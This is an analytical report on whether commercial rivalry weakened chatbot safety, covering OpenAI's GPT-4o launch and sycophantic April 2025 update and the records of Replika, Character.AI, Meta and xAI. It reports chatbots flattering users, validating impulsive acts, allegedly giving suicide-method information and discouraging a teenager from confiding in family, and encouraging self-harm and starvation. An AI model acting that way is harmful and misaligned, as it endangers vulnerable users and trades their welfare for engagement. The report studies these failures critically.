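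Only the judgement about sycophancy is based on direct tests of chatbot users' preferences. "Ignored" is the least certain label, because someone who never opens a safety document may not know it exists, may not understand it or may not care.

A property's category can also depend on how a maker provides it. Few people would object to a chatbot that recognises a suicidal user, but many may object if it interrupts a crime story with a helpline number. A maker that reduces those false alarms could make users object less to crisis handling, though they still could not see how well it would work when they needed it.

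## Did rivalry weaken ChatGPT's safeguards?

Rivalry probably influenced some of OpenAI's decisions about ChatGPT, but the public evidence does not establish that it weakened a particular safeguard. The strongest evidence that it did is an unproved allegation that OpenAI cut short its testing of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model from 2024, to launch it before a Google event. A sycophantic update in April 2025 was the clearest decline in a safety property that users cannot see, but it has no clear link to a rival. Competitive pressure was most evident in an internal "Code Orange" in October 2025, when OpenAI was strengthening several safeguards.

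The allegation that rivalry weakened ChatGPT's safeguards appears in a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, adds that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line. Bereaved families were still pursuing their cases in San Francisco in December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

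In the table, "documented" means OpenAI published the information, "reported" means it comes from the press, and "alleged" means it comes from a lawsuit.

| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Guidelines tell ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm | Documented |
| 8 May 2024 | The first Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, tells ChatGPT to stay in conversations about mental health | Documented |
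| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI presents GPT-4o a day before a Google event, after a shortened safety review | Alleged, as to the motive and the review |
| 12 February 2025 | A revised Model Spec puts more weight on users' freedom | Documented |
| 24–28 April 2025 | OpenAI releases a sycophantic update and begins withdrawing it | Documented |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o, users object, and GPT-4o returns for paying customers | Documented, except for the objections and the return, which are reported |
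| 26 August 2025 | OpenAI says its safeguards can weaken in long conversations | Documented |
| October 2025 | "Code Orange" sets a target for daily users, and OpenAI announces plans for adult content | Reported |
| December 2025 | "Code red" makes improving ChatGPT the company's priority | Reported |
| 2026 | ChatGPT begins using warning signs from earlier conversations | Documented |

### What the rules said about self-harm

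OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly on feedback from human reviewers, who follow written guidelines. It published some of these guidelines, which Fortune (2023) dated to July 2022, alongside *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023). There, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes refused when it shouldn't and sometimes failed to refuse when it should. OpenAI set out the later rules in the first Model Spec (2024) and its revision (2025).

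| Situation | July 2022 | May 2024 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks for help with self-harm | "provide a refusal such as 'I can't answer that'" | "must not encourage or enable self-harm" | "must not encourage or enable self-harm" |
| A user talks about their distress | No separate rule in the passage that the Raines quote | "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood"; "should not change or quit the conversation" | "create a supportive, empathetic, and understanding environment"; "should never change or quit the conversation" |

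The Raines argue that the 2022 guideline banned any discussion of suicide and that OpenAI dropped the ban in May 2024 to keep people talking. But the guideline covers only requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, and someone who types that they want to die is not requesting such content. Reviewers may still have rewarded flat refusals to such messages.

OpenAI also dates the change earlier. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), it says it has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and to "shift into supportive, empathic language". If so, ChatGPT's behaviour changed more than a year before GPT-4o and the Google event. But OpenAI published this account on the day the Raines sued, so it had a reason to prefer the earlier date. Transcripts from 2023 could show which account is right.

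OpenAI's written rule on self-harm hardly changed in the February 2025 revision. The Raines also allege that the revision weakened this rule, because OpenAI left self-harm off a list of "disallowed content" and put it under the heading "Take extra care in risky situations". But the May 2024 rules had no list with that name. The revised Spec still banned encouraging or enabling self-harm, and neither users nor the businesses that build on OpenAI's models could override the ban. OpenAI also added an instruction to recommend immediate help whenever a user is in imminent danger.

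The revision did loosen other restrictions. In a note added to *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI said it wanted people to explore and create "without arbitrary restrictions" while keeping guardrails against real harm. The revised Spec also gave businesses wide freedom to set their own rules, reasoning that businesses with overly restrictive rules would be "less competitive in an open market". OpenAI therefore expected competition to discourage products from refusing too much, and it relied on its own fixed rules to prevent them from refusing too little.

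Neither Spec described exactly how ChatGPT behaved when that Spec was published. OpenAI said in May 2024 that it had not yet used the document in its current form, though parts of it came from earlier training guidelines. In February 2025 it said that its models did not yet fully reflect the new version. A change in the Spec's wording is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT's replies changed.

### Why staying in the conversation could be dangerous

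There is a good argument for a chatbot to keep talking with someone who admits to suicidal thoughts. That person may have told nobody else, and may feel rejected by "I can't answer that." In both Specs, OpenAI lists changing the subject as a wrong response to such an admission, though those passages cite no clinical evidence. A chatbot can keep talking while refusing to discuss methods and urging the person to call someone. The replies that the Raines describe would have broken the ban on enabling self-harm in either Spec, so ChatGPT's failure to follow its rules matters more than OpenAI's rewording of them.

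But an instruction to keep talking is riskier if the safeguards sometimes fail. Suppose ChatGPT gives a dangerous reply to one message in 1,000 from a suicidal user. Someone who sends ten messages has about a 1% chance of receiving at least one, while someone who sends 300 has a 26% chance. The Raines say Adam sent more than 300 messages in a single day during his final weeks.

The failure rate may also rise as a conversation goes on. OpenAI said in August 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first but give an answer that breaks its rules "after many messages over a long period of time". The company said it had learned this "over time" but didn't give a date.

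The Raines point to test results that OpenAI published when it released GPT-5 that month. On requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o had a perfect score in single-message tests but scored only 73.5% in conversations with several messages. The Raines infer that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single messages. The two tests may have differed in other ways, so conversation length may not explain the whole gap.

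The instruction to stay in the conversation was available for anyone to read from May 2024, but the public learned of these weaknesses only 15 months later. A user who studied the Model Spec would have found a reasonable rule and a firm ban on enabling self-harm.

OpenAI may not have known how often conversations went wrong. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or distress. The Raines allege that an automated system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. Both could be true if the system flagged messages that nobody reviewed, since a company can't learn of such failures from its logs unless someone checks them.

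### Did OpenAI rush GPT-4o to beat Google?

The *First Amended Complaint* makes the most direct claim about rivalry. The Raines allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch to 13 May after learning that Google would present its new Gemini model on 14 May. They say OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week to meet that date, and Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. They quote an employee as saying that colleagues had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. They also say that the team that tested for catastrophic risks later called the process "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it".

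Later lawsuits repeat the claim. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) attributes the rush to a fear of falling behind other AI companies. Florida alleged in June 2026 that OpenAI wanted to beat Google, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. The Raine, Carrier and Florida suits are not three independent confirmations, because the Raines attribute the one-week figure to press reports and the Carrier complaint contains the same employee's remark about the party.

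If the allegation is true, the case meets all four conditions for blaming competition. Google's event put pressure on OpenAI before the company chose a launch date, testing before release got worse, and users received the model sooner. A monopolist might also launch too early, but it would have no rival's event to beat by a day.

Even then, this would not show that the rush contributed to Adam Raine's death. If OpenAI tested GPT-4o with single messages, a few more weeks of the same tests might have revealed nothing about long conversations. Raine died 11 months after the launch, and by early May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. It had several opportunities to add a better test, so even if the rush caused a gap in testing in May 2024, it does not explain why the gap was still there a year later.

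### The fault that users noticed

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its reward signals in training. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

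OpenAI then tried the new version on a small share of users. They liked it and, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, were more likely to come back each day. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company had no sycophancy test that a model had to pass before release, and it went ahead because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

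The trial seems to conflict with the experiments in which people did not reward extra sycophancy. But the update also changed ChatGPT's memory and gave it fresher information, so users may have preferred it for other reasons. They also tried it in their own everyday conversations, where flattery may have been more welcome than in an experiment about investments or public policy.

OpenAI's most vocal users complained immediately after the full release. One mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's background instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, three days after the rollout ended.

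The reversal was partial. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which Altman also considered too sycophantic. The company kept that version because it was better at maths, science and coding. The most obvious flattery disappeared within days, but a milder form remained until GPT-5 became the default model in August. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. It did not establish how many of these cases sycophancy caused.

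OpenAI reacted to the flattery within days, but did not publicly acknowledge until August that its safeguards weakened in long conversations. This fits the theory that firms respond faster to faults that customers can see. Part of the difference is technical, because OpenAI could undo an update by restoring the previous version, but may never have had a version whose safeguards held up over hundreds of messages.

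The episode also does not show that users punished OpenAI by leaving. Three days was probably too short to measure departures. People in the trial had returned more often, so usage figures alone would have given OpenAI a reason to keep the update. OpenAI seems to have withdrawn it because of public complaints and embarrassment, which protect users only from faults that enough people can recognise.

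### GPT-5, "Code Orange" and "code red"

GPT-5 was less flattering than GPT-4o and challenged delusional ideas more often. OpenAI says GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist whose team compared the two models, told The New York Times that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but still missed harmful patterns in longer conversations.

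Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying customers, and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. People who switched back got the warmth they wanted from a model that had scored worse on safety in OpenAI's own tests. This is the clearest case of users' wishes reversing a safety improvement, though only for those who chose GPT-4o, because OpenAI kept GPT-5 as the default.

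It is less clear that rivals caused the reversal. Subscribers could have moved to another chatbot, which gave OpenAI a reason to please them. But a monopolist might have done the same, because some angry subscribers would have cancelled even without an alternative. OpenAI has not published figures on how many people left after losing GPT-4o, or where they went.

Evidence of competitive pressure appears two months later, in October, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He said that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned of the message from four employees with access to the company's internal chat. The message cannot have caused GPT-4o's return,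 which happened earlier.

In the same month, Altman said that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. The company let customers choose among personalities and planned to allow erotic conversations for adults from December, though it later postponed them. It is not clear whether the Code Orange came before or after these decisions. In December, Altman reportedly declared a "code red" after Google released a strong new Gemini model, and told staff to put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of projects such as advertising.

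A target for daily users doesn't necessarily conflict with safety, because a safer product could also attract people. It would be more worrying if OpenAI tried to meet the target by making existing users more dependent. In a study that OpenAI ran with MIT, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

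OpenAI added safeguards during the same period. It said an October update helped ChatGPT recognise distress and calm conversations down. By November, ChatGPT was suggesting breaks in long sessions, OpenAI was searching conversations for discussions of suicide, and parents could receive alerts if their children indicated plans to harm themselves. OpenAI's (2025) Model Spec of 27 October replaced the phrase "refusal or extra caution" with "refusal or safe completion", meaning an answer that leaves out the dangerous part. In 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which let its models grow more cautious as warning signs build up across conversations.

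No published test shows that crisis handling got worse after the Code Orange or the code red. But such tests would not measure whether ChatGPT had become better at making people attached to it. A company can improve its chatbot's responses to suicidal messages while making the chatbot warmer and harder to give up.

### Rivalry, error or an interest in engagement?

| Episode | Did pressure from rivals come first? | Did a hidden property fall? | Did users notice a gain? | Do other explanations fit worse? |
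|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on staying in the conversation, May 2024 | Unclear, as the change may date from early 2023 | Not shown | Probably, in warmer replies | No, concern for people in crisis fits too |
| GPT-4o's launch, May 2024 | Alleged | Alleged: less testing | Yes, an earlier launch | Yes, if the allegation is true |
| Revised Model Spec, February 2025 | Not shown | Not in the written rule on self-harm | Fewer restrictions, at least on paper | No |
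| Sycophantic update, April 2025 | Not shown | Yes, sycophancy rose | Yes, in the trial | No, error fits too |
| GPT-4o's return, August 2025 | Unclear | Yes, for those who switched back | Yes, warmth | Unclear |
| "Code Orange" and "code red", late 2025 | Reported | Not shown | Yes, a choice of personalities | Unclear |

Error is a good explanation for the April update, since OpenAI plainly did not intend to release a model it would withdraw within days. But OpenAI made the error by trusting measures of what users liked over the doubts of its own testers, and competition might encourage that habit.

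Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, three years before OpenAI added one to its release process. Having a test doesn't prove that Claude was less sycophantic, but it suggests that a company under similar competitive pressure could choose to test for sycophancy earlier.

The hardest explanation to rule out is that OpenAI would have wanted more engagement even without rivals. It has needed billions of dollars from investors, who expect more people to use ChatGPT and pay for it. In early 2023, OpenAI hired a company to track how often people used the chatbot, and by April 2025 the rate at which users returned had become an important measure of success.

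OpenAI denies that its goal is to hold people's attention and says it doesn't judge success by time spent. A spokesperson told The New York Times that the company does track whether users return, because this shows that they find ChatGPT useful. Return visits are a fair measure of usefulness for someone who wants help with spreadsheets, but less so for a lonely person who returns because the chatbot always agrees with them, and the figure doesn't separate the two. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 treat its models' sycophancy as evidence that it was trying to increase engagement. Even if they are right, a monopolist could have the same aim, so this wouldn't show that competition was the cause.

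In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, some OpenAI employees worried that users of Replika, a companion chatbot built on the company's technology, were becoming dependent on it. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. By 2025, when it had far more competition, it planned to lift the ban. That is what one would expect if rivalry weakened safeguards, but the comparison is rough because competition was not the only change. In 2021 the ban cost OpenAI some business from developers, whereas by 2025 it affected a product with 800 million weekly users, and the company was preparing to check their ages.

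The lawsuits may produce better evidence. Internal schedules could show when OpenAI first planned to launch GPT-4o, how much testing it cancelled and whether anyone mentioned Google. Records from August 2025 could show whether OpenAI restored GPT-4o because subscribers were moving to rivals or cancelling without switching.

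## What did makers of companion chatbots do when safety cost them users?

Makers of companion chatbots tightened their rules mainly after regulators, lawsuits or journalists had exposed a problem. After customers protested, Replika restored part of what it had removed. Character.AI closed its main feature to about a tenth of its users and kept it closed. Meta and xAI offered permissive chatbots and restricted them later. Competition may have encouraged them to be permissive, but public data do not show whether users left stricter chatbots for more permissive ones, which is the most direct test of whether competition puts safer chatbots at a disadvantage.

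| Firm and date | What changed | Which way safety moved | What rivals were doing | What users did next | What forced the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February–March 2023 | It removed erotic role-play, then restored it for existing customers | Stricter, then partly back | Some companion apps still allowed it | Many protested, and some said they were leaving | Probably an Italian regulator, then customers |
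| Character.AI, late 2025 | It ended open-ended chat for under-18s | Stricter, with gaps | Meta still offered characters to teenagers | About 10% lost access, but nobody has shown where they went | Pressure from regulators, the press and probably lawsuits |
| Meta, 2025–2026 | It deleted rules allowing romantic talk with children, then paused characters for teenagers | Reportedly looser, then stricter | Character.AI was popular with teenagers | Unknown | A leaked document |
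| xAI, 2025–2026 | It launched flirtatious companions and a "spicy" image tool, then limited the tool | Looser, then partly stricter | Larger rivals refused most such requests | Many used the image tool, but movement between apps is unknown | Its own strategy, then regulators |

### Replika's partial retreat

Luka, the maker of Replika, charged about $70 a year for a subscription that let customers make the chatbot their romantic partner, and its advertisements promised racy pictures and role-play. Reuters reported in March 2023 that 250,000 of Replika's 2 million users paid.

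In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people and the lack of a real age check. Luka removed erotic role-play that month, in Italy and elsewhere. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the regulator was the cause. Users wrote that their companions had turned cold or died, and moderators of a Replika forum posted suicide-prevention resources.

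In late March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before 1 February, but not for newer customers. One would expect this from a company that feared cancellations, because new customers had no earlier version to miss. But the date someone joined is a poor way to sort people by risk, since long-standing users may have been the most attached. OpenAI made a similar choice two years later when it returned GPT-4o to paying customers only.

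Rivals may have made Luka's position worse, because users on the forums recommended other companion apps to each other. But, as with GPT-4o's return, a monopolist might have done the same to avoid cancellations.

### Why a startup launched what Google would not

Character.AI lets people create characters and talk with them. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded the company in 2021 after working at Google on LaMDA, a model built for human-like conversation. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit against the company and both founders, alleges that Google's executives kept LaMDA from the public because of unresolved safety and ethical concerns.

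An interviewer asked Shazeer in April 2023 why Google had held back. He replied that large companies worry about "launching products that can say anything", and guessed that they weigh the risks against the potential gains. A startup could move faster, so he wanted to build the product and "launch as fast as we can".

Shazeer's explanation is close to Klein and Leffler's theory of reputation. Google had a famous name and large profits to lose in a scandal, while a new company had almost nothing. New entrants can therefore make the products on sale less safe overall, even if existing firms don't change theirs. The founders also seem to have benefited from taking the risk, because Google licensed the company's technology in 2024 and rehired them both.

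Kentucky alleges that the founders knew the product was not ready when they launched it in September 2022, because they had not finished safety work that they had endorsed in a research paper that February. Kentucky also says in its complaint that they left Google after a public controversy over LaMDA in June 2022, which conflicts with its statement that they founded the company in 2021. The founders could still have known about Google's concerns from their work there, even though the controversy came later.

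Kentucky filed its lawsuit in January 2026 with many passages blacked out, and released the full text on 7 October. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes several conversations from 2025 that appear in the full text. In one, a character insulted a user who felt bad about their appearance and recommended starvation. In another, a character encouraged someone who was thinking about self-harm. The circumstances of these chats and the ages of some of the users are unclear.

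The most useful evidence of what Character.AI knew is an email to its help centre in March 2025. A user reported that a chatbot had mocked them for having a mental illness and told them to throw themselves off a bridge. The company could see that message, but other users could not. Character.AI therefore had at least one warning seven months before it announced limits for minors, though a single email does not show how common such replies were or whether senior staff read it. The published examples show what the chatbots wrote but not why the company tolerated it, so they are little help in judging the influence of rivals.

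Oberoi tried Character.ai's chatbots in October 2026 and could not reproduce the behaviour alleged in the lawsuit (*Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, 2026). The company had added crisis tools by then, so the chatbots may have become safer, or the trial may have been too short to reveal the fault.

### Closing the main feature to a tenth of users

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November, after first limiting them to two hours a day. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the change would affect about 10% of the company's 20 million users, and that the company called its measures more conservative than those of its peers. The company said it was responding to news reports and to regulators' questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly".

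Coinlive's *Character.AI Faces User Backlash After Viral Deletion Prompt Sparks Mass Departures* quotes Karandeep Anand, the chief executive at the time, predicting that "some users will churn". He denied that lawsuits had determined the timing and pointed instead to research on chatbots' psychological effects. His denial is hard to accept in full, because the company was then defending a suit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old user. It and Google settled that suit in January 2026. Still, no law required such a broad restriction, and if Character.AI had cared only about not losing teenagers to its rivals, it would have waited for them to act first.

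According to Sherwood News, the company softened the change for some young "power users" by giving them several more weeks of hour-long chats with their existing characters. This may have been a sensible way to avoid a sudden loss, but it also kept the heaviest users on the product longest.

Kentucky's lawyers say children could get around the restriction by entering a false birth date, and that it did not cover Stories, a feature in which users under 18 set up scenes between characters. According to company records described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), Character.AI had more than 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025, and more than 2.1 million of them had a declared age under 18. That is also about 10%, which suggests that the company may have based its estimate of how many users it would lose on declared ages. A coalition of state attorneys general thinks the company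 probably classed many other minors as adults. If so, Character.AI lost fewer users to the restriction than it should have.

Fortune (2025) quotes a critic who objected that the company had kept the design features that make people emotionally dependent, which also affect adults. Users and journalists can easily see when a company excludes minors, but they would find it harder to see whether it had made the product less habit-forming for everyone else, which might also cost the company more.

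### Did the restriction ruin the company?

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, less than a year after it shut minors out. The accounts do not support the conclusion that this safety measure caused the bankruptcy.

*Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites 404 Media's report on a court declaration by Colin Adams, Character.AI's latest chief executive. According to the declaration, the company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Its revenue in its best month was therefore about half its average monthly spending on computing in 2025.

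If under-18s brought in 10% of Character.AI's revenue and used 10% of its computing, losing them would have cost the company at most $0.53 million a month in revenue and saved about $1 million in computing, so it would have saved money overall. The real shares are unknown, and teenagers may have watched more advertisements or chatted for longer, which would raise both figures. But Character.AI was still losing $8–9 million a month in August 2026, far more than a tenth of its users could plausibly have brought in.

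Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, adds that Character.ai partly blamed its legal costs but considered the business unsustainable even without them. Minors may have been worth more to the company as evidence of growth for investors than as a source of income. That value disappeared when investors stopped supplying money. A restriction that drives users away is easier to accept when those users were losing the company money anyway, so this case is weak evidence of what a profitable maker would do.

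The company had meanwhile saved money in ways that could have driven adults away too. It moved to cheaper processors, and it stopped developing its own large models and adapted freely available ones instead. It also added advertising to the app in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. Any fall in its total traffic after November 2025 could reflect these changes as much as the restriction.

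The sale will test whether a voluntary safeguard survives a change of owner. In October, the attorneys general warned that a buyer could reverse the limits on minors at any time. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names the winning bidder as Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which offered more than $32 million for the platform. Investors had valued its maker at $1 billion in 2023. The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of under-18 users, and says it will keep the existing safety standards. In early December, the sale still needed court approval. The accounts of minors whom Character.AI has recorded as adults would presumably transfer with the rest, and a buyer that needs to recover its money will have the same reasons as the old owner not to look for those minors.

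In 2025 Disney also demanded that Character.AI remove Disney characters, partly because, it said, some of the chatbots were sexually exploitative and damaged Disney's reputation. Character.AI removed them. Disney had a valuable brand to protect and the legal power to act, while a parent with the same complaint could do little more than delete the app.

### Meta's private rules

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, offers chatbot characters inside apps that teenagers already use. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had pushed staff to loosen the chatbots' limits to make them more engaging. Employees recalled him saying that he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and would not miss out on this. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards. If the employees are right, his remark is the clearest sign of rivalry in the four cases, because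 he named competitors as the reason for haste.

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document on what its chatbots could say. The rules allowed the chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, but not to describe sexual acts to them. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was genuine, called the examples of such conversations mistaken and said it had deleted them after Reuters asked.

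Meta then told its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, and to avoid romantic talk with them. In January 2026 it announced that it would pause teenagers' access to its characters while it built a new version. Its best-known rival, Character.AI, had already taken a similar step, so Meta risked losing fewer teenagers to that rival than if it had moved first.

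This episode meets only some of the conditions for blaming competition. The reported pressure came before the leak, and users got livelier characters. But nobody has published results from the same test run on Meta's chatbots before and after the loosening, or shown that Zuckerberg's remark led to the rule about children. Staff might instead have got that rule badly wrong while trying to describe acceptable role-play in a document of more than 200 pages.

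### xAI sold the lack of limits

xAI openly marketed its chatbot, Grok, as willing to do what its rivals refused to do. When it introduced Grok in 2023, it promised answers to "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". In July 2025 it added Ani, a flirtatious animated companion that became more intimate as users talked to it, and soon afterwards an image and video tool with a "spicy" setting.

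Around the start of 2026, people used Grok on the social network X to undress women, and in some cases children, in ordinary photographs. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations in January. X first limited the image tool on its network to paying customers, which reduced its use but also made a hazardous feature a benefit of subscribing. X then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

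Most of the people in the photographs were not the customers who asked for the pictures. The harm fell on others, as it does when a lenient garage passes a polluting car, so better-informed customers would not have stopped it.

xAI also had less visible weaknesses. Aaronson and Moreno found that its technical documents concentrated on severe, large-scale harm more than on risks to individual users. Grok also did much worse than the ChatGPT and Claude models when Peart and colleagues scattered the signs of a crisis. A customer who chose Grok for its frankness would probably not have known about either weakness.

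### Hidden from whom?

Models of hidden attributes can explain why a maker neglects age checks or crisis handling, but not why it advertises erotic role-play, because that feature is not hidden. Each of the four firms offered a mix of hidden and advertised attributes.

| Firm | Permissiveness that users could see | Lapse that they, or others affected, could not easily see |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | Erotic role-play | Lack of a real age check |
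| Character.AI | Open-ended role-play with almost any character | Weak age screening and harmful replies to people in distress |
| Meta | Flirtatious characters | Written permission for romantic talk with children |
| xAI | "Spicy" companions and images | Poor recognition of scattered signs of distress |

The distinction between what users can and cannot see is harder to apply to teenagers. A 14-year-old who chooses an app and flirts with a character on it can see that the chatbot allows this, but the parent who let them install it cannot. Meta's rule allowed this kind of behaviour. Politicians and parents reacted within days of Reuters publishing the rule, although the chatbots' users could already see the behaviour.

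Buyers might also take advertised permissiveness as a warning about the rest of the product, since a firm that boasts of refusing little may spend little on crisis handling. But they could not rely on this, because a maker could allow adult fiction and still respond carefully to someone in danger. Replika's attempt to remove one feature for everyone suggests that makers do not always find it easy to do both.

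### Where did the teenagers go?

If safety puts a firm at a competitive disadvantage, users should move from firms that tighten their rules to firms that have not. Character.AI's restriction is an unusually good test of this because it took effect on a known date and applied only to minors.

A fall in Character.AI's traffic would not be enough to show that rivals had undermined its safeguard. Suppose that of every 100 minors who lost access, 40 entered a false birth date and stayed, 30 moved to a less restricted app and 30 gave up companion chatbots. The company would record 100 fewer minors and 40 more adults, but only the 30 who moved would be evidence that competition had weakened the safeguard. The 40 who stayed would point to poor age screening, which could happen under a monopoly too.

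The better measure compares how much time under-18s and people aged 18 to 20 spent on other companion apps before and after November 2025. Both groups saw the same advertising and the same decline in Character.AI's service, but only the younger group lost open-ended chat. If only the younger group's use of other apps rose, the restriction would be the likely reason.

The usual traffic figures cannot support this comparison. Sherwood News notes that Similarweb, which estimates website visits, does not report under-18s separately, though its data show that Character.AI's users are much younger than ChatGPT's. App stores, phone makers and the rival apps probably hold better records, but the rival apps have little reason to publish theirs.

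The remaining evidence is indirect. Replika's users talked about leaving, and Coinlive's headline describes "mass departures" from Character.AI, but neither is a count of people who joined a rival. Anand's forecast shows that Character.AI expected losses, and Luka's retreat suggests that Luka feared them. Makers may weaken safeguards because they believe users will leave, even if few would. That belief could do as much damage as real departures, but better data might correct it.

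### The cases nobody hears about

These four episodes are public because somebody was harmed, leaked a document or sued. That makes them a poor sample for measuring the effect of competition.

In a hypothetical group of 40 companion apps, 20 face fierce rivalry and 20 face little. Ten in each group weaken a safeguard, so rivalry has no effect. But the apps facing fierce rivalry are better known, and journalists discover eight of their ten lapses and only two of the other ten. Anyone who studied only the known lapses would find four times as many under fierce rivalry and might blame competition for a difference caused by press attention.

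The bias can also make competition look less harmful than it is. Users who leave a stricter app may go to small apps, which few reporters or regulators watch, so the worst effects of competition could be the least visible. Firms also announce when they add restrictions but not when they loosen them. Character.AI published its new limits on its blog, while Meta's rules became public only through a leak. A list of public announcements would therefore make the industry look more cautious than it is.

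Some firms resisted similar pressure. In October 2025, days after OpenAI announced plans for erotic conversations, Microsoft's head of consumer AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said Microsoft would not offer them. Microsoft wanted more users for its Copilot chatbot, which had fallen well behind ChatGPT, so rivalry alone does not force a maker to copy its competitors.

However, Microsoft could afford to refuse because it earns most of its money from businesses, which might object to an erotic product under its name. Google had similar reasons for keeping LaMDA private. A closer comparison would be a company that earned all its money from companion chatbots and had strict rules from the beginning. If such companies do lose business to less safe competitors, some will have closed before anyone studied them.

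## Do rivals release too early, and can they agree to wait?

Rivals may release AI products too early when the first to launch keeps most of the customers, or when each fears that the other is about to launch. An agreement to wait can help, but only if firms can check on each other and lose something by breaking the agreement. The leading AI companies' written safety promises have allowed them to follow a less careful rival, and a joint promise may break competition law. Rivals can also agree to make a product worse in ways that customers don't notice, as three German carmakers did with diesel exhaust.

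Users can see when an AI product launches, but not how long the company spent testing its safety. That is why the allegation that GPT-4o's launch was rushed came out through the press and a lawsuit, not through customers.

### Two firms and a launch date

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms, each with a new AI product that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its product now, or test it for one period and then decide. Tests never fail a safe product, but they may miss an unsafe one. Release reveals whether a product is safe, because an unsafe one does obvious damage and its maker withdraws it. If only one firm releases early and its product is safe, that firm keeps more than half the market after its rival enters. The two products may also share flaws, since AI companies build on similar methods.

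Suppose the products are either both safe or both unsafe. A firm alone in the market earns $100 million per period from a safe product and pays $100 million for the harm from an unsafe one. If both firms are in the market, they split these amounts equally. The table applies the model's formulas to three invented cases and gives each firm's expected profit in millions of dollars.

| Case | Both release now | Both wait | Release alone | Wait while the rival releases | Result |
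|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% chance of being unsafe, perfect tests, first firm keeps 80% of the market | 17.5 | 22.5 | 26.0 | 9.0 | Both release |
| The same, but first firm keeps 65% | 17.5 | 22.5 | 19.3 | 15.8 | Both release or both wait |
| 60% chance of being unsafe, tests catch 75% of unsafe products, first firm keeps 60% | 10.0 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 16.0 | Both wait |

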